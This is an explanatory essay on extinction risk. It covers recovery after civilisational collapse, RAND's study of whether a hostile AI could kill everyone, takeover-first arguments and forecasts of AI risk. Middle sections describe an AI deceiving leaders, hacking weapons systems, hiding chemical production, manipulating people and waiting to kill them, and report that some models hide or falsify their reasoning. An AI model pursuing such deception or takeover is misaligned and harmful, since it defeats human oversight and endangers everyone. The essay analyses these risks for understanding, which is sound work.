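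Many people remained in the region after the western Roman Empire collapsed, and the same was true of the Maya cities of the southern lowlands. Millions of Maya are alive today. Small, isolated societies have sometimes done worse. A few thousand Norse farmers lived in Greenland for more than 400 years, then disappeared in the fifteenth century, after the climate had cooled and trade with Europe had declined. Some may have sailed away. Inuit, who had different skills, remained. The Norse are a better model than Rome for the last few thousand people on Earth, so their fate is a good reason to take the danger to small populations seriously.

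### The centuries afterwards

Survivors could get through the first generation after a collapse and still die out later. Someone who replied to the forum post *nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* agreed with its title but objected that a war might leave civilisation more exposed to future dangers. A reader of Rodriguez's post suggested that survivors might regain powerful weapons before rebuilding the treaties and governments that restrain their use.

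Abandoned nuclear power stations are a more immediate worry. The world had about 440 civilian reactors when Rodriguez wrote, and some depend on generators to keep their fuel cool. If the cooling failed, these reactors could melt down and make large areas dangerous. But Chernobyl contaminated less than 60,000 square miles, mostly at levels that weren't deadly. Australia covers nearly 3 million square miles and has only one reactor, which is used for research. Operators might also have time to shut reactors down in a slow collapse. Meltdowns could kill many more people but would be very unlikely to reach every group of survivors.

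Another reply is that people have already used up the easiest coal, oil and metal ores, so a second industrial revolution would be harder than the first. In a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and published in 2022, Rodriguez agrees that fuel would be a problem but expects scrap metal, machines and books to more than make up for it. In her best case, civilisation would regain modern technology in 100 to 3,700 years. Her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

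*Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* describes the philosopher Karim Jebari's less hopeful argument that industry may have been a lucky accident. Farming began independently in many places, but industry began only once, even though China and Bengal seemed to have most of what it required. Rodriguez replies that trade already connected much of the world by then, so the first industrial revolution would have spread before a second could begin independently. One industrial revolution is too little evidence to show which of them is right. If Jebari is right, humanity might never regain its potential after a collapse. That would be an existential catastrophe but not necessarily extinction, because people could go on farming for a very long time.

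To estimate the danger during recovery, Rodriguez uses the natural extinction limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, which gives her a 97 to 99.99% chance of recovery. Her estimate is probably too optimistic, because the limit comes from a lineage that usually lived across large parts of the world. A few thousand people in one region would be in much more danger. If their yearly risk were 1 in 10,000, they would have a 31% chance of dying out within 3,700 years.

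The survivors' risk of extinction would fall as they multiplied and spread. Growing by 0.5% a year, 5,000 people would become a million in a little over 1,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction stayed at 1 in 10,000, the chance of extinction over that time would be about 10%. The danger would come mainly from ordinary disasters such as droughts, storms or outbreaks of disease, which could kill everyone in one valley but not people on several continents. Disasters large enough to threaten people on all those continents are rare. Rougier and colleagues (2018) estimate that an eruption the size of Toba happens once every 60,000 to 6 million years, so the chance of one in any given 1,000 years is below 2%.

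Long-lasting global warming is harder to dismiss, because it would affect every group of survivors at once and continue throughout the recovery. When she published the draft, Rodriguez wrote that she had become more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly for this reason. Farming began only after the climate became warm and stable about 11,700 years ago. If extreme warming made farming much harder, survivors would have to live by hunting, fishing and gathering wherever conditions allowed, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years before temperatures returned to present levels. Estimates of how many people the Earth could support in this way in today's climate range from about 10 million to 100 million. The number could be far lower on a much hotter planet with fewer animals, but it would have to fall by more than 99.9% to leave only a few thousand people.

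## Whether an AI set on killing everyone could succeed

People who survived a war or a collapse would face hunger, disease and bad luck, but a hostile AI might also search for survivors. In May 2025 Michael Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, one of the few detailed studies of whether an AI that aimed to kill everyone could do it. They did not consider whether any AI would have that aim.

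### The hypothesis

Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis by examining three ways an AI might cause extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet. They counted only the death of the whole species, not societal collapse.

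The study's results are more informative where it finds a danger than where it doesn't, because one convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one among three methods can't confirm it. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a scenario that might well work doesn't count against it if experts are unsure.

### Nuclear weapons

Vermeer's team thinks that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. People live in too many places for the bombs to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The world has about 48 million square kilometres of farmland, including pasture, so each warhead would have to contaminate nearly 4,000 square kilometres, about the area of Rhode Island.

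Even if the AI bombed the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. This is limited reassurance, since hardly any large land animals survived that impact. The famine studies are better evidence that people would survive, because they project many survivors in countries such as Australia. But those studies model wars in which governments target their enemies, and an AI that wanted extinction could target the places where people would otherwise survive.

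The AI would also need someone to launch the weapons, or a way to launch them itself. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, RAND researchers considered three possibilities: a government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false data, or it could break into the control systems. They concluded that strict safeguards rule this out "at present", but that giving AI a role in launch decisions could change that, according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

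### Pathogens

RAND's researchers took disease more seriously. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But his team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly.

The main obstacle would be reaching everyone. Communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. If one person in 1,000 lived in a place that closed its borders in time, about 8 million people would survive however deadly the diseases were. The AI would then have to infect the survivors or kill them in some other way, after the pandemic had killed many of the people who kept its computers running. The researchers could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but they did not rule it out. ABC News reports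 that the researchers still pictured humans overseeing and carrying out such an attack.

### Deliberate heating

Vermeer's team doesn't think ordinary climate change could cause extinction, even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and some stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of such gases, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

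The Sociable quotes their conclusion that this is "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They were also unsure how AI would be instrumental in causing it. A government could in principle do the same without AI, so the result is mainly evidence against the idea that humanity is too widely spread to kill.

Hiding production of the gases would be extremely hard. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that someone seemed to be making a banned industrial gas, because emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Making RAND's total would require hundreds of times that much each year, even if production were spread over 50 years. In RAND's scenario, an AI stockpiles the gases before releasing them, but people would probably notice an industry of that size. The planet would also take decades to heat up fully, although stopping production after a release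 wouldn't remove the gases already in the air.

### What the AI would need

RAND's researchers identified four requirements:

1. The AI has the aim of causing human extinction.
2. It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It can persuade people to help and can hide what it is doing for long enough.
4. It can keep going without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

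Vermeer says an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. That seems right for a plan that involves hunting down survivors. It is less clear for deliberate heating, because the gases would keep trapping heat after the AI stopped working. The Sociable's list of requirements for that method leaves out the AI's ability to survive without people.

The requirement that an AI aim to kill everyone is the hardest to reconcile with the usual argument about misaligned AI. Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but many people who fear AI expect it to kill us as a side effect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thought an AI might wipe us out "in an effort to accomplish some other goal".

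These views partly overlap, because an AI that wanted land and energy might decide to get rid of people first, which would give it the aim that RAND requires. They differ on an AI that never decides to kill anyone but builds so much machinery that the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a case that none of RAND's three methods covers. Chin allows for something like this in a classification of AI risks, where a sudden loss of control requires an AI to be competent but not to intend the result.

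### Which requirements look nearer in late 2026

A person could give an AI the aim of killing everyone by typing it in. In 2023 someone gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted on Twitter, but it had almost no means of achieving its goal. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports that the *Lancet* study's warning also concerns people who misuse AI, though the chance of this remains low. Hardly anyone wants to kill the whole species, including themselves, but one such person with a sufficiently capable AI would be enough.

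There is no good evidence that any AI has independently developed the aim of causing human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally agree today's chatbots aren't plotting to end the world.

Mills reported that some models hide or falsify their reasoning, so AI deception looks much nearer than it did when RAND published its study. But hiding a worldwide chemical industry for years would be far harder. An AI that found willing helpers might not need to hide as much, but other companies and governments would have many chances to notice what those helpers were buying and building.

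Progress on physical control is harder to judge. Axios wrote that AI would have to get much better at several things, including gaining access to real-world systems, long-term planning and resisting shutdown. It cited the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that current systems could not cause a loss of control. Breaking into a company's computers, as unreleased models did in the Hugging Face hack, is an advance towards physical control, but it doesn't give an AI control of a laboratory or an army.

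Some barriers also depend on AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with a proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus progressively more harmful, according to ABC News. Such research can also lead to better vaccines, so a company can't always tell why someone is asking. A misaligned AI working for itself would not have to go through a company's filter.

AI looks furthest from being able to survive without people. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Some of these might be enough for it to survive in one region. But computers break down, and making new chips requires a long chain of mines, chemical plants and specialised factories, all of which still depend on human workers. An AI that killed most people today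 would probably stop working soon afterwards.

That gives an AI that values its own survival a strong reason to keep people alive for now. An AI that cared only about extinction would have much less reason to do so, provided that its method could kill everyone who remained after the AI had stopped running. If robots improve, an AI could also avoid the problem by waiting.

### Control first, killing later

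The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, thinks RAND's study overlooks the most important possibility. In its view, an AI would only need to gain control first, and could then cause extinction by any method and at any speed.

Its example is the Dutch surrender in May 1940. The German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and a country of 9 million gave up because further resistance seemed pointless. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants, whereas RAND was asking whether an AI could kill everyone in the world.

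An AI that had already won control would face fewer of the obstacles RAND describes. It wouldn't have to hide a chemical plant from inspectors. It could make people build the robots it needed, and wait to kill them until it no longer depended on human workers. Remote communities would have nobody to warn them, or might already be under its rule. The organisation also suggests that an AI could gain control with little violence by manipulating what people read and believe, or by stealing money and paying people to work for it.

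The Dutch surrendered after Germany had invaded with a large army, overcome much of their defence and threatened to bomb Utrecht as well, so the death toll from the bombing does not by itself explain the surrender. An AI without soldiers or robots could not have occupied the country after the bombing. The Dutch also expected most people to survive the surrender. A population that knew surrender meant death would have much less reason to stop fighting, so an AI might have to hide its aim until it had taken control.

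The occupation that followed supports the argument more than the surrender does. The occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, and controlling the country made this much easier because they could use its population registers, its railways and many of its officials and police. Yet the Dutch population as a whole was larger in 1945 than in 1940, because the occupiers wanted the country's labour and produce and had no plan to kill everyone in it.

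An AI in control might likewise have no wish to kill everyone. Gruetzemacher expects that even a loss of control which nobody could reverse would not always end in extinction. People might instead live indefinitely in a dystopia, or on the margins of a world that AI ran. The chance of extinction through AI is therefore

P(extinction) = P(control) × P(extinction, given control) + P(extinction without control)

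where "control" means that an AI gains lasting power over humanity. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, a 20% chance that extinction would follow, and a 0.1% chance that an AI would cause extinction without first gaining control. The total is 2.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the takeover. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the objection. RAND's work mostly concerns the last term, and a small last term doesn't make the total small.

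Other researchers at RAND study loss of control as a separate problem. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, advise governments and developers to build stronger safety cultures and more secure systems. But estimating the total risk of extinction requires combining the two subjects.

The objection is strongest against the claim that killing everyone is too difficult, but it doesn't show that a takeover is likely. An AI would still need to defeat or deceive governments, and people who recovered even part of their power might stop it before it finished. It would have unlimited time only if people could never regain control.

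### Does a critic have to name a method?

The Existential Risk Observatory also objects that RAND examined only three methods. A superintelligence might think of others, and three researchers can't reliably predict the plans of something far more intelligent than they are.

A defender of the study can reply that critics should name a method that would work. Otherwise, they could dismiss any evidence of safety by saying that a cleverer mind would find a way around it. The people most worried have described few such methods in detail. Chin notes that research on sudden loss of control tends to focus more on prevention than on concrete scenarios, and uses a fictional story about biological weapons and drones as an example. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over AI companies' behavior, wrote in September 2026 that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", ABC News reported.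 Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissed the doomsday arguments as science fiction.

MIRI uses a comparison with chess to argue that an AI could succeed even if we can't predict how, since you can be sure that Stockfish will beat you without knowing which moves it will play. But that confidence comes from a very large number of games under fixed rules, and nobody has observed a conflict between a superintelligence and a civilisation.

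The history of technology gives better support for the possibility that a method exists which nobody has yet identified. In 1900 nobody could have explained how a single bomb might destroy a city. Until recently, a list of possible extinction threats would probably have left out mirror bacteria. Anyone who found a workable method would also have good reason not to publish it, so the lack of a published method is weak evidence that none exists.

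Any new method an AI invented would still have to obey physics and reach people on every continent. However clever an AI is, it can't produce a million warheads without factories and material. Unknown methods should therefore worry us more if an AI already has laboratories, industry and time than if it has just escaped from a company and has only stolen computers to work with.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one route, but that any claim about the total risk also requires examining other routes and shared weaknesses. This applies to both sides of the debate. By that standard, RAND's result is reassuring about nuclear weapons but does not establish a limit on the danger from AI.

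Vermeer's advice against halting AI development goes further than his evidence. He argues that people care a great deal about the benefits of AI and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Whether he is right depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and his team was sceptical of attempts to estimate that. He also proposes fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the strongest greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. These proposals are easier to accept, and most of them would help whether the attacker was an AI or a person.

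### A fast takeover and a slow extinction

RAND's researchers expect even an extinction caused by AI to unfold slowly. Greenhouse gases would take decades to heat the planet fully, and a pandemic would leave scattered groups that the AI still had to reach. People often imagine the extinction in MIRI's argument happening much faster, with everyone dead within weeks or months.

The researchers also think a capable attacker would probably use several methods together. According to The Sociable, they wrote that a disease would not need to be as lethal if the attacker followed it with nuclear strikes on the survivors. They added that a smaller population would be more vulnerable to natural disasters, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived at first to rebuild.

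An AI attack that used several disasters sounds much like the combined route to extinction, except that the AI could choose the disasters and their order. It could aim each new disaster at the places that had escaped so far, including the remote communities that would tend to survive one disaster after another if there were no adversary.

A single AI could therefore be enough to cause extinction, even if people died from war, disease and heat over many years. MIRI could be right that the takeover would be fast, and RAND could be right that the deaths would be slow.

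A slow extinction would give people time to respond, for instance by cutting off the AI's power or destroying its factories. But the extra decades would not save the species if the AI had already won permanent control.

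## What forecasts say, and how risk is divided among causes

Vermeer's team at RAND was sceptical of attempts to put odds on extinction through AI, but many people have tried. Most of them think AI is the most likely cause of extinction. Their estimates of the probability range from about 1 in 200,000 over a century to MIRI's figure of more than nine in ten. Hardly anyone has estimated how much of the danger would come from AI alone and how much from AI together with something else.

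### The main estimates

In 2008 Bostrom and Anders Sandberg asked people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks how likely humanity was to die out by 2100. The median answer was 19% overall, 5% from superintelligent AI, about 2% from disease and 1% from nuclear war. The survey was informal, and people who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most.

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are better known. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from misaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total is 1 in 6, which includes 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers. He warns that any of the figures could easily be three times too high or too low. In a 2024 talk, he said that since he wrote the book, the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war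 had risen.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) estimated the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, which Hadshar sets out in an article on AI forecasts. He gave a 65% chance that people could build AIs capable of strategic planning by 2070, and an 80% chance that they would have strong reasons to use them. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that looked attractive, and a 65% chance that some of the dangerous ones would seek power and do enormous damage. The product of these four probabilities is about 14%. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

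Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome from humans losing control of AI, and their median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI could lead to that outcome. Small changes in wording evidently shift estimates as much as many real disagreements do.

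According to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10% in September 2026.

The table compares these estimates with those from the 2022 forecasting tournament. A dash marks a cause that an estimate does not cover.

| Estimate | Period | Outcome | AI | Disease | Nuclear war | All causes |
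|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, 2008 | By 2100 | Extinction | 5% | 2% | 1% | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | By 2120 | Existential catastrophe | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | By 2070 | Existential catastrophe | 5% | – | – | – |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | By 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | By 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 0.012% | 0.074% | 1% |
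| AI researchers, 2023 | No limit | Extinction or permanent loss of power | 5% | – | – | – |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Next decade | Death of all humans | Over 10% | – | – | – |

Forecasters agree more about AI's share of the total risk than about how large that total is. Ord's total is 17 times the superforecasters', but AI makes up about 60% of his and 38% of theirs. AI's share is 50% for the specialists and 26% in the 2008 survey. Forecasters also disagree about which risk comes second. Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered disease to cause extinction.

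The agreement about AI is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of these people have read one another's work. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the tournament's report as saying that about 42% of its experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists. Ord's and Bostrom's work is very well known in that community.

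### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on disease, and Anderson both count 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's article must have swapped the two numbers, because its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, read one another's reasons and tried to persuade one another. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive arguments. They couldn't pay anyone in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for distant dates they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for correctly predicting what other participants will forecast.

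The tournament's organizers kept the questions on extinction through disease out of the main tournament, because written explanations of how a pandemic could kill everyone might suggest methods to someone who wanted to cause one. Participants answered those questions in separate surveys without explaining their reasons. Fourteen specialists in biological risk answered the first survey but only seven answered the last, so the specialists' median of 1.01% for disease comes from seven people. Bridget Williams writes that every group rated disease less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause extinction. This is hard to reconcile with the specialists' lower median of 0.55% for nuclear war, though with so few people one changed answer could reverse the order.

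The superforecasters' figures for catastrophe help to explain why they put AI first for extinction:

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Disease | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to go on to kill nearly everyone. This difference fits the argument that an AI could search for survivors, and it also fits their forecast for food. According to Bridget Williams, both groups gave about a 6% chance that world crop production would fall by at least 70% within three years at some point this century, and most thought nuclear war was the most likely cause. The superforecasters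 therefore thought such a fall was about 80 times as likely as extinction through nuclear war.

The superforecasters' estimates for AI, nuclear war, disease and other natural disasters add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from all causes. For catastrophes, the same sum is about 8%, close to their total of 9.05%. The rest of the extinction risk might come from combinations of dangers, or from causes the forecasters weren't asked about. The gap might also be partly statistical, because adding up the median answers to several questions doesn't generally give the median of people's totals. If the gap is mostly combinations, they would make up more of the superforecasters' extinction risk than AI does, but we can't tell from the published medians.

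### Why the two groups disagreed

Four months of argument barely changed either side's views. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when the subject is so far in the future that nobody will prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried others were.

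The teams' written reasons include most of the arguments about AI made earlier in the debate, and a few others. Some sceptics said an AI might look for resources in space instead of on Earth. People who were more worried suggested that AIs might fight one another for resources and kill humans as a side effect.

One participant, Peter McCluskey, thought the discussion was too thin to change minds. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and that participants had to divide their attention among too many questions. Many of the superforecasters he met suspected that recent progress in AI was hype. According to another comment on the institute's announcement, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

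Forecasters who gave a higher risk for AI also tended to give higher risks for disease and nuclear war. General pessimism may therefore explain part of the gap between them, along with what they know about each danger. But the gap was widest for AI and narrowest for nuclear war, so pessimism can't explain all of it.

The people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower risks. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median for extinction through AI was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI specialists. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the future, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

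People have little practice estimating probabilities this small. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought superforecasters and experts would be less prone to this, and that seems likely. But even a hundredth of that effect would be larger than any disagreement in the tournament.

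### How the forecasts have fared

When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* was published, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%.

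Both groups made the opposite mistake about clean technology and expected too much change. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median specialist expected 600,000. The actual figure was about 10,000. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

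The institute found that people who did well on the short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than people who did badly, so the short-range results don't show that we should believe the specialists' 3%. A forecaster can be wrong about when AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

A follow-up survey gives a better idea of how far faster AI progress should have moved the superforecasters' estimates. The superforecasters who answered it gave a median 0.225% chance of extinction through AI by 2100. When the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI able to replace human workers cheaply, would exist by 2070, they gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. The AI specialists went from 2% to 6%. Part of both increases may be unrelated to AI, because the second question asked about extinction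 from any cause. Even a superforecaster who became certain that such AI was coming would therefore give a much lower chance of extinction than the specialists, so most of the disagreement is about what a very capable AI would do.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the organisers went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most didn't want to change their forecasts. Nobody has repeated the whole tournament since, so its figures date from before ChatGPT's release.

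### The Lancet Commission's two threats

The *Lancet* commission's report put the tournament's figures back in the news in October 2026. Natalia Kanem, a co-chair of the commission, said that nuclear war and malicious AI carried a "non-zero" risk of human extinction this century. Anderson confirms that the commission's odds of extinction through AI come from the tournament, where superforecasters gave 0.4% and AI specialists gave 3%.

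The commission also presents the tournament's numbers as risks from malicious use. The tournament asked whether AI would cause extinction, whether or not anyone misused it, so a specialist who feared only a misaligned AI acting on its own would have contributed to the 3%.

The commission's shortlist of two depends on what it chose to count. Dockrill writes that it left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely this century, and mirror life because it is too early to quantify the danger. According to Cribb, climate breakdown is a real extinction risk in later centuries, which a forecast that stops at 2100 would miss.

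The other 15 threats include obesity, smoking, air pollution and poor education. The commission measured them in years of healthy life lost, and estimated that the best and worst plausible futures for obesity differ by 23.1 billion such years, about 46 times the toll of COVID-19. But it calculated each threat's burden separately, so the burdens can't be added together. If a man with little education smokes, becomes obese and dies of a heart attack at 50, the same lost years are counted under all three threats. This problem is familiar to health researchers, and forecasts of extinction have it too.

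### How much weight one insider deserves

Hubinger's estimate is about nine times that of the tournament's AI specialists, even though his period ends about 14 years earlier. The specialists gave a 1.1% chance of extinction through AI by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 0.03%.

He has the advantage of having seen four more years of progress than they had, and of working with models the public can't use. But he is one person, and his job, studying how AI might go wrong, tends to attract people who already think the danger is large. Journalists noticed his estimate because it was so high and because a colleague, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned in protest, so they would not have reported an Anthropic researcher's estimate of 0.1%.

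Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that the researcher considers current risks low and that his 10% estimate applies to a future without proper safeguards. Anderson cites two other well-known estimates alongside it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI, and Elon Musk gives a 20% chance of annihilation. Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes that leave most people alive.

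### Shares that add up to more than 100%

None of the surveys in the table gives a separate figure for extinction from two dangers together. This matters because the same set of beliefs can support either AI alone or a combination as the likelier route.

Suppose someone thinks extinction could come about in four ways this century, with these invented odds, and that no two of them can both happen:

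- 3% through AI alone
- 0.2% through an engineered disease alone
- 0.1% through nuclear war alone
- 2% through a disease that someone could make only with the help of AI

The total is 5.3%. Without advanced AI, the first and last routes would disappear and the total would fall to 0.3%, a drop of 94%. Without engineered diseases, the total would fall to 3.1%, a drop of 42%. Preventing nuclear war would reduce the original total by 2%. These reductions add up to 138% because the last route needs both AI and an engineered disease, so it is counted under both.

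There are several ways to make the shares add up to 100%:

| What to do with the 2% | AI | Disease | Nuclear war | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it all as AI | 94% | 4% | 2% | – |
| Count it all as disease | 57% | 42% | 2% | – |
| Split it equally | 75% | 23% | 2% | – |
| List it separately | 57% | 4% | 2% | 38% |

Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. Each of these rules is valid for a different question. A government that wants to know how much it would gain by stopping advanced AI should use 94%, even though that figure overlaps with the one for disease. Someone who wants to know whether AI could cause extinction unaided should use 57%.

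AI comes first under every rule here, but only because the invented odds gave AI alone such a large share. If AI alone instead had a 0.5% chance and everything else stayed the same, the total would be 2.8%. Removing AI would still cut that total by 89%, so a forecaster could reasonably call AI the greatest danger. Yet AI alone would account for only 18% of the risk, and the combination for 71%. People who say AI is the main cause and people who say a combination is the main route would then both be right.

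If asked about "extinction caused by AI", this person would probably answer 2.5%, close to the tournament specialists' 3%. So we can't tell from the 3% whether the specialists had in mind an AI killing everyone by itself or in combination with other dangers.

Some specialists may have had such combinations in mind. The specialists in biological risk gave higher odds than the superforecasters for very deadly pandemics, but similar odds for the specific routes they were asked about, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons. Bridget Williams suggests they might have been thinking of a route outside those questions, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. They might also have failed to connect their answers to one another.

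Shares can also add up to less than 100%. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone by 2050, and if it doesn't, a slow poison certainly will by 2300. Extinction is then certain. Removing AI wouldn't lower the risk at all, and removing the poison would only halve it, so the two shares add up to 50%. Deaths attributed to a fast danger can be ones that a slower danger would have caused anyway, and a forecast that ends in 2100 leaves out the slower one.

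### Ord's risk factors

Ord has thought about this more carefully than most people who publish estimates. He separates existential risks, which could cause a catastrophe directly, from "risk factors", which make one more likely by some other route. He borrows the idea from medicine, where doctors call smoking a risk factor for heart disease. His measure is the same as the calculation above:

contribution of a factor = P(catastrophe as things stand) − P(catastrophe without the factor)

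His main example is war between great powers. He guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk this century would disappear if we knew no such war would happen. A tenth of 1 in 6 is about 1.7 percentage points, roughly 17 times his figure for nuclear war as a direct cause. War would contribute mostly by increasing other dangers, perhaps because countries at war would rush to build new weapons and stop cooperating on safety. He also mentions environmental collapse, economic stagnation and a breakdown of the international order as possible risk factors.

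The list of odds in his book gives 0.1% for climate change and 10% for AI. He thinks AI is far more likely to be the direct cause, but these odds don't mean he thinks it is a hundred times as important. A hotter world could also make war more likely, and war could make a reckless race to build AI more likely. The risk from that chain would appear in his list under AI.

Ord also discusses how to add up risks that aren't independent. He puts the risk from AI at 10% and from engineered pandemics at 3.3%. If the two disasters could never happen in the same future, the chance of at least one would be 13.3%. If they were independent, it would be about 13%. If every future with the pandemic were also a future with the AI disaster, it would be only 10%, and preventing just the pandemic would not lower it. So the total can lie anywhere between the larger risk and the sum. These calculations assume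 that each danger would be enough by itself. They leave out the case that matters most to people who expect a combination, in which neither danger is enough alone but both together are.

War and environmental damage are contributing factors in this sense, and Ord's method could in principle measure their effects. So far he has estimated the effect of only one, and he calls that estimate a guess.

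### What a better survey would ask

A survey could estimate the combined risk without asking about it directly. It would ask for the chance of extinction by 2100, and then for the chance if nobody built advanced AI, if nobody could engineer a disease, and if neither existed. The risk that needs both is

P(extinction) − P(without AI) − P(without engineered disease) + P(without either)

The first set of invented odds gives 5.3 − 0.3 − 3.1 + 0.1 = 2%, the correct answer. Respondents would have to assume that removing one danger left the others unchanged. That is a large assumption for AI, because AI might also help scientists make vaccines.

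The method needs more precise answers than people can give. If each of the four answers could be off by half a percentage point, the result could be anywhere from 0 to 4%, and many published estimates are smaller than half a point. A survey could reduce the noise by asking the same people all four questions and having them check that their answers are consistent.

Both groups in the tournament answered a practical question that doesn't depend on how anyone divides the total. Hadshar reports that when asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing such disasters, or assign 100 new researchers, superforecasters and specialists both gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters made one exception, at the end of the tournament. Asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on prevention, they gave the most to nuclear war.
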